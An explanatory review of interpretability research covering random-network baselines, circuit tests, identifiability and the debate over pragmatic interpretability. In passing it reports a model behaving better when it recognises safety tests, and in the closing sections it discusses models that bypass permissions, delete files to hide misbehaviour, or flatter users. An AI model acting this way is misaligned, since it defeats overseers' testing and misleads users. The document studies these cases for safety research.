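A control is most useful when it can use the same shortcut as the probe it is compared with. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success after patching. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

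### Readable features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights, and with a control in which each token received new random numbers every time it occurred, leaving nothing consistent to label. Another language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored how well it could use the labels to recognise the tokens that activated each feature.

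In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, and close to chance for the control. In the smallest models, they scored better for the trained networks. Features from random networks tended to be active on only one token or a few, while those from the later layers of trained networks were active on a wider variety. The average score doesn't reflect this difference, presumably because a feature that responds to one token is easy to label accurately.

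A readable feature in a random network is not necessarily false. Suppose an activation is x = 2a + b, where a is the direction for "Texas" and b the direction for plural words. If a layer multiplies x by random weights W, the result is

Wx = 2(Wa) + Wb

The directions have changed, but the strengths, 2 and 1, are the same. An autoencoder that finds the direction Wa can correctly label it "Texas". The label accurately describes what activates the feature, but we can't conclude from it that training created the feature or that the model uses it. Heap and colleagues also give small examples in which random layers seem to make this kind of structure clearer, though they leave open how much of their results comes from random layers preserving the structure or making it clearer.

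Heap and colleagues acknowledge a study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs because its concepts are already rare and separate in the input.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained target model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. These baselines scored 0.87 for label accuracy, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at using features to change one fact without changing others.

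But the most successful baseline was only partly random, because its encoder could learn freely and its directions could move from their random starting points until the cosine similarity fell to 0.8. With completely fixed directions, the score for changing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. The tests therefore detect some of what an autoencoder learns, but an autoencoder with random directions can still achieve most of a high score.

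Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. This fits evidence from real models that common features recur between runs while rare ones often do not. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders in general.

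### Circuits compared with random circuits

A proposed circuit also needs to be compared with random parts of the network, since they may reproduce some of the behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out three strict tests and two more flexible ones.

| Test | What a circuit must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outperform the full model about as often as the full model outperforms it |
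| Independence | Leave behind, when removed, a network whose performance is unrelated to the full model's |
| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as those on a randomly added path |
| Sufficiency | Match the model's behaviour better than 90 percent of random circuits of a chosen size |
| Partial necessity | Cause more damage when removed than 90 percent of random circuits of the same size |

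The researchers applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into networks and four discovered in trained networks. One of the four completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by programmers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
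| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between "Mary" and "John" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The researchers could remove about half the connections in the circuit for years, and about a fifth of those in the circuit for names, without making either less faithful. But all four discovered circuits were much better than random ones. The circuits for names and years matched the model better than random circuits 90 percent as large as the whole model. The other two matched it better than random circuits 30 percent as large as the model.

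Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. But the circuit for Python documentation failed this test when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model. Removing the circuit for names or the one for years did more damage than removing the whole model, though only with one of two ablation methods. Damage is therefore an unreliable measure on its own.

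The failures in the first two strict tests are more informative than the passes, because a circuit passes whenever the data do not show a difference. That is more likely with little data, and the researchers did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

### The doctor neuron

Doing better than a null model shows that there is something to explain, but not which explanation is right. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation neuron for which "it responds to doctors" and "it responds to men" fit the training data equally well. Comparing the network with a random one cannot distinguish between these explanations.

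| Person in the sentence | In the training data | Neuron responds to doctors | Neuron responds to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Yes | Active | Active |
| Female teacher | Yes | Inactive | Inactive |
| Female doctor | No | Active | Inactive |
| Male teacher | No | Inactive | Active |

A sentence about a female doctor could help distinguish between the rival explanations, but a million more sentences like those in the training data would not. Lee and colleagues mention a real case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not generalise to ordinary web text.

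### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted rival explanations in networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, had learned the function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either.

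The researchers first found 85 circuits that gave every right answer without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold the steps. They found 159 mappings, including some for each algorithm, in which every swap of activations had the effect that the algorithm implied.

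As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

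These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because any circuit that gave the right answers by itself was counted, and two circuits counted as different even if they differed only in a connection that had no effect on the answers. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they come from interventions. All the networks were tiny compared with a language model, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why.

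### Too little evidence or too many causes

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from its rivals. Once a researcher has fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, this means that it has a lower error than every other admissible explanation. Explanations that differ only trivially, such as by swapping the names "0" and "1", count as the same explanation.

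*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons this can fail. Underspecification means the evidence is too limited to separate the rivals, as with the doctor neuron. Overdetermination means the network contains several causes, each enough to produce the behaviour. In the paper's example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every neuron outside it to 0. Interventions on those neurons then have no effect on the circuit's output.

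| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, with A set to 1 | Input 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, three circuits fit the network's behaviour perfectly: one with only neuron A, one with only neuron B, and one with both. Preferring the smallest circuit does not identify the right one, because the two single-neuron circuits are the same size and fit equally well. Setting each neuron to 1 in turn shows that only the circuit with both neurons matches the full network.

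Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer explanations, for example by using simpler probes, or by testing inputs on which the rival explanations disagree. Overdetermination requires more precise interventions, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the causes. Neither remedy guarantees that only one explanation will remain. The highly flexible maps that scored 100 percent on random networks show that even interventions can fail to distinguish a real mechanism from an invented one.

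### Four kinds of failure

The paper treats the lack of a unique explanation as one of four ways an interpretability claim can go wrong. The examples of misspecification and non-identifiability here come from earlier sections.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on chance | Brain activity in a dead salmon | Repeat the analysis with other seeds and data, report the uncertainty and correct for the number of tests |
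| Misspecification: no allowed explanation fits well | Describing a circle of weekdays as one direction | Report the remaining error and consider other forms of explanation |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | The doctor neuron | Test cases where the rivals disagree, allow fewer explanations, or report all that remain |
| Mismatch: the measurement does not concern the claim | Concluding that a network computes sentiment because a probe can detect it | Compare with null models and limit the claim to what the test measured |

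Researchers need to know which failure they face, because a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, collecting more data reduces estimation error, but it can also make two incompatible explanations look equally certain.

The choice of null model matters because each one tests something different. Randomizing the weights of the whole network tests whether training made a difference, while randomizing only one block of layers tests whether that block made a difference. A partly trained version can show when during training the result first appeared.

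### Whether one valid explanation is enough

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues favour the pragmatic view that rival explanations are harmless if each helps people predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Realists hold that a network follows one particular algorithm, which an explanation should identify. Méloux and colleagues note that realists have the most reason to care about identifiability, since they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

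The comparison with physics supports the pragmatic view only when rival explanations agree on every prediction that matters. Explanations of networks often agree only on the inputs and interventions that someone has tested. Either account of the translation neuron is good enough for a developer who only expects sentences like those in the training data, but a regulator looking for gender bias needs to know which is right. Similarly, the circuit with only neuron A explains every ordinary output of the two-neuron network, but an engineer who relied on it to disable the behaviour would remove A and find the output unchanged.

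One valid explanation seems to be enough when all the remaining rivals imply the same answer to the question being asked. A tester can sometimes establish this by working out what each rival implies, without finding a unique explanation. Even a practical test needs a null model, because an explanation that helps people do a task may help them no more than one produced from a network with random weights.

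## Whether predicting a model is the same as understanding it

Suppose an explanation passes every test of prediction, so that anyone who uses it can forecast the target model's outputs without error. A short argument concludes that it must be a good explanation:

1. To understand why something happened is to see that it was to be expected.
2. An explanation that passes every test of prediction shows that each output was to be expected.
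3. An explanation is good if it gives people an understanding of what it explains.
4. Therefore, an explanation that passes every test of prediction is good.

The philosopher Carl Hempel originated the idea that understanding means knowing what to expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel held that an explanation is a valid argument from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. For example, Newton's laws and the present positions of the sun and Mars imply where Mars will be next year.

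But some arguments of this form explain nothing. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole's shadow is 10 metres long, it follows that the pole is 10 metres high, but the shadow does not explain the height. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so we can expect that a particular man who takes them will not, but the pills are not the reason. A common view is that these arguments fail to explain because they do not cite causes.

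### The barometer

A barometer predicts storms because low air pressure both lowers its reading and brings storms. Suppose the pressure is low on 20 days out of 100, and storms come on 16 of those days and 4 of the other 80. If the barometer is always accurate, the chance of a storm is 80 percent when the reading is low and 5 percent when it is high. If someone instead sets the needle by tossing a coin each morning, the chance of a storm is 20 percent whatever the needle shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability*, the person must set the needle independently of the pressure. If they checked the pressure first and set the needle to match, the reading would still predict storms without causing them.

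The philosopher James Woodward based his interventionist account of explanation on this kind of test. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) summarises the account, in which C causes E if some intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must affect E only through C. A good explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, an explanation of the electric field around a wire should mention the wire's charge but not its colour, because changing the charge would change the field and changing the colour would not.

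In the loan example, home ownership was like the barometer, since it predicted most decisions without affecting any. Tests on altered applications can rule out explanations based on such features, but the lookup table would still pass them, even though it gives the model's decisions without showing how the model makes them.

Tests that change the network's internal states would require an explanation to cover the intermediate steps too. But an opaque predictor could conceivably pass even these tests, and a person who relied on it would have to consult it again for every new case. Hempel's premise should therefore be changed to say that understanding requires both knowing how the outcome would have differed under other conditions and being able to work this out oneself. Perfect predictions under intervention are strong evidence of that knowledge, but not of the ability to work it out.

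### An opaque interpreter with a good record

Natural-language autoencoders raise this problem in practice because they are about as hard to interpret as the models they describe. In 2026, researchers debated whether trust in such tools should depend on their simplicity or on how well people have validated them.

Those who favour simplicity point out that a verbalizer can invent details, whereas a simple probe gives only a score for one property. They accept that validation matters most. Biologists trust AlphaFold, a complex system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because they have checked its predictions. But nobody knows the right answers to the most important questions about AI models, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers. They argue that people should trust complex tools less where validation is impossible.

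Whether a claim can be tested doesn't depend on how complex the tool behind it is. One researcher used a simple method, reading the weights of a small text-predicting network directly, and concluded that the network had learned the grammar of brackets. A few test sentences suggested that it hadn't, since it attended to the latest bracket without tracking how deeply the brackets were nested. An opaque tool can also lead to a claim that is easy to check. For example, researchers used descriptions of Claude's activations to find the faulty Russian training examples.

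The reply seems right about claims that someone can test. For claims that no one can test, a tool's record helps only if those claims resemble the ones it was tested on. For example, a barometer's reading falls when someone carries it up a mountain, even if no storm is coming. A person who knows that it measures air pressure can correct for the altitude, but a person who knows only that it has predicted storms at sea level will expect a storm. Users of an opaque interpreter are like the second person, because they do not know which changes would make it unreliable.

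*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a compromise in which an AI assistant is trained to predict a model's behaviour from its activations but must pass the information through a form that people can inspect. In one such system, an encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions using only that list. People can read the list, but the decoder may use a concept differently from what its label suggests, much as an autoencoder can reconstruct activations from consistently false descriptions. The paper also suggests rewarding the assistant for improving people's own predictions, which would discourage such mismatches, at least where someone can check the answers.

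### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that rewards understanding as well as correct prediction. The aim is to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some number b. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is extremely long. An empty proof shows only that accuracy is at least zero. Someone who understands the model's mechanism should be able to prove a high b with a short proof.

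The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks had one layer each and were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. Their attention weights, which set how much each part of the input counted, were about 3.4 times as large for any number as for the number one below it. The networks then mostly copied the number with the most weight. For the input (3, 7, 5, 6), the weights would be roughly 0.5, 72, 6 and 21 percent, so the network would output 7.

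This account is only approximately true, so a proof has to allow for whatever the account leaves out. Causal scrubbing replaces the unexplained activations with random ones, but a proof must hold even for the worst values those activations could take. The table shows average results for four of the 102 proof strategies, with the number of calculations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations |
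|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assume the worst order | 95.3% | 2²⁵, about 34 million |
| Also use the rule that attention increases with a number's size | 70.2% | 2²¹, about 2 million |
| The same, without an improvement described below | 34.9% | 2²¹, about 2 million |

The last two rows show how understanding a network can improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose the network is right whenever f + g is positive, and f and g both depend on a number y. As an invented example, let f be 5 and g be −4 when y is 1, and let f be −4 and g be 5 when y is 2. The sum is always 1, so the network is always right. A quick proof that adds the worst value of f to the worst value of g gets −8, which guarantees nothing. Someone who knows that g depends almost entirely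 on y can add most of g to f for each value of y before looking for the worst case.

Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were tighter when the simplified account of attention fitted the network more closely. A measure of faithfulness should show this pattern, but the fit accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation in the guarantees, even for the strategy with the clearest trend.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small errors with no describable pattern. If 100 independent errors are each either 0.1 or −0.1, their sum is typically about 1 in size, but a proof must allow for a sum of 10. When the researchers simplified several parts of the network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why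 such errors cancel out. They also could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together, whatever method produced the explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies them to networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of a few objects, and treats a tighter bound or a shorter proof as a sign of a more complete explanation. A lookup table scores poorly on this measure because of its length. But length here means the amount of computation, so a computer might find a short proof that no person could follow.

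### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks for an estimate instead of a guarantee, so it need not assume worst-case noise. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in 2026, an explanation of a network is an estimate of its performance deduced from its structure rather than from sample runs. One network, with 10 weights, finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of two. ARC calculated from the weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 cases, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

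ARC also measures the total surprise of the facts an explanation relies on, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads. For this network, the researchers checked the signs of the 10 weights and the sizes of four of them (14 bits), which of two quantities was larger in four cases (4 bits), and that two other pairs of quantities were equal to within one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). The total is 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no more than the bits of selection that training needed to find the network. Checking every case separately in a deep network would fail this test, because the number of cases grows exponentially.

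ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432. In the larger network, the researchers worked out what five of the 16 neurons approximately compute, such as the largest number so far. They used the idea to build a network by hand that was right 99 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained one. Their account of the neurons was readable and partly correct, but it was not enough, because they could not use it to make a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability", because its eventual aim is an algorithm that makes such estimates, whether or not a person can follow them.

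### Whether only usefulness matters

Stephen Casper, a researcher on AI safety, argues in *EIS II* that engineers should judge interpretability tools only by how useful they are compared with every other method. His fictional example is based on a real failure in 2015, when Google's image software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In it, Alice traces the neurons involved and supports her hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When someone edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it starts labelling many gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain few Black people. Retraining the model on more representative data mostly solves the problem.

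The story shows that inspecting a network is not always the best way to repair it. The story is weaker evidence against understanding, because Alice's hypothesis was false in some respect and failed when tested by intervention. Bob's account was also causal, since it implied what would happen if the data were different. A reader of the story noted that Google's actual remedy, still in place in 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. That prevented the offensive label without anyone having to find out why the model had confused the images.

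In late 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now chooses a practical safety goal, finds a measurable task that tracks progress towards it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and concluded that it had learned little from measuring how well they rebuilt activations. It learned more when it tested a prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found the prediction mostly false.

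The team's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda (2025) stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. The researchers understood little of what the model was doing, but the result still depends on the causal claim that subtracting the direction reduced the model's awareness of being tested rather than simply disrupting its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

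*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the compromise from the other side, arguing that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. But researchers can do both, because Nanda's team also accepts tests of understanding as measurable tasks. One such task is to find the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving its users. A researcher who predicts that change correctly has learned something about the cause of the deception.

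### The case for full mechanisms

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives two reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* to keep seeking complete mechanisms. First, some hypotheses are hard to distinguish by behaviour, such as whether a model is honest or only behaves well while it expects to be tested. Second, people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will fail on a new kind of model. Gao compares using a method without knowing why it works to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs again, a repair that can easily fail later.

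Gao also sees measurable progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a model chooses between "Mary" and "John". His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be simpler instead of explaining an existing one. He adds that every current method still scores zero on the strictest measures.

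A critic replied that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks it is worth attempting.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) also defends the search for deep causal theories, and compares doing without them to studying epidemics without genetics. But he admits he has no success story in AI safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI corrected it without analysing the model's internal mechanisms. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when that testing starts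 to fail. This approach seems reasonable. The work on Sonnet 4.5 comes close to the success he was looking for, though it came from only a partial understanding of the mechanism.

### Claims about what a model "believed"

Reports on new models sometimes make claims like "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior", an example from Karvonen and colleagues. No output can confirm this directly, because the model might have written the same code just to tidy up. But some such claims imply that the model would have behaved differently in other circumstances. The tests in the table are illustrations.

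| Claim | What it implies | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The model bypassed a permission because it viewed this as legitimate | It would not have done so if it had thought the bypass was illegitimate | Add a clear prohibition to the prompt and run the model many times |
| The model deleted a file in order to hide its misbehaviour | It would have kept the file if there had been nothing to hide | Repeat the task with the misbehaviour removed from the record |
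| The model's activations represented concealment while it wrote the code | Nothing about its output | Compare the activations with those from known cases of concealment |
| The model felt justified, whatever it would have done or represented | Nothing that anyone could observe | None |

Even the testable claims are hard to test cleanly. If the model obeys the new prohibition, it may previously have thought the bypass was legitimate, or it may have known that it was not and stopped only because an explicit rule made punishment seem more likely. *Causation and Manipulability* describes the same problem in medicine, where giving patients a useless drug can help them through the placebo effect. In both cases, the intervention changes more than the cause under study. Obedience therefore does not establish the reassuring claim, although ignoring the prohibition would count against it.

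Sometimes nobody can run the test, for instance because the model is no longer available or because the test would give it the power to do real harm. Similarly, geologists cannot move continental plates to show what caused an earthquake. They can study simulations, but a small simulation may leave out processes that matter at full scale. Researchers can likewise test a tool on a model with an implanted motive, as in Anthropic's audit, but such a motive may be easier to detect than one that arose by itself.

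A tool's readings can still count as evidence. Suppose a tool's output mentions concealment in 60 percent of cases where a model is known to have concealed something and in 20 percent of other cases. A mention is then three times as likely if there was concealment, so an investigator who had put the chance of concealment at 10 percent should raise it to 25 percent, assuming the same rates hold for the case at hand. Readings taken after the act need particular care. Karvonen and colleagues note that a representation of past deception could differ greatly from an intention to deceive. If the output only repeats evidence from the transcript that the investigator has already considered, the estimate should stay at 10 percent.
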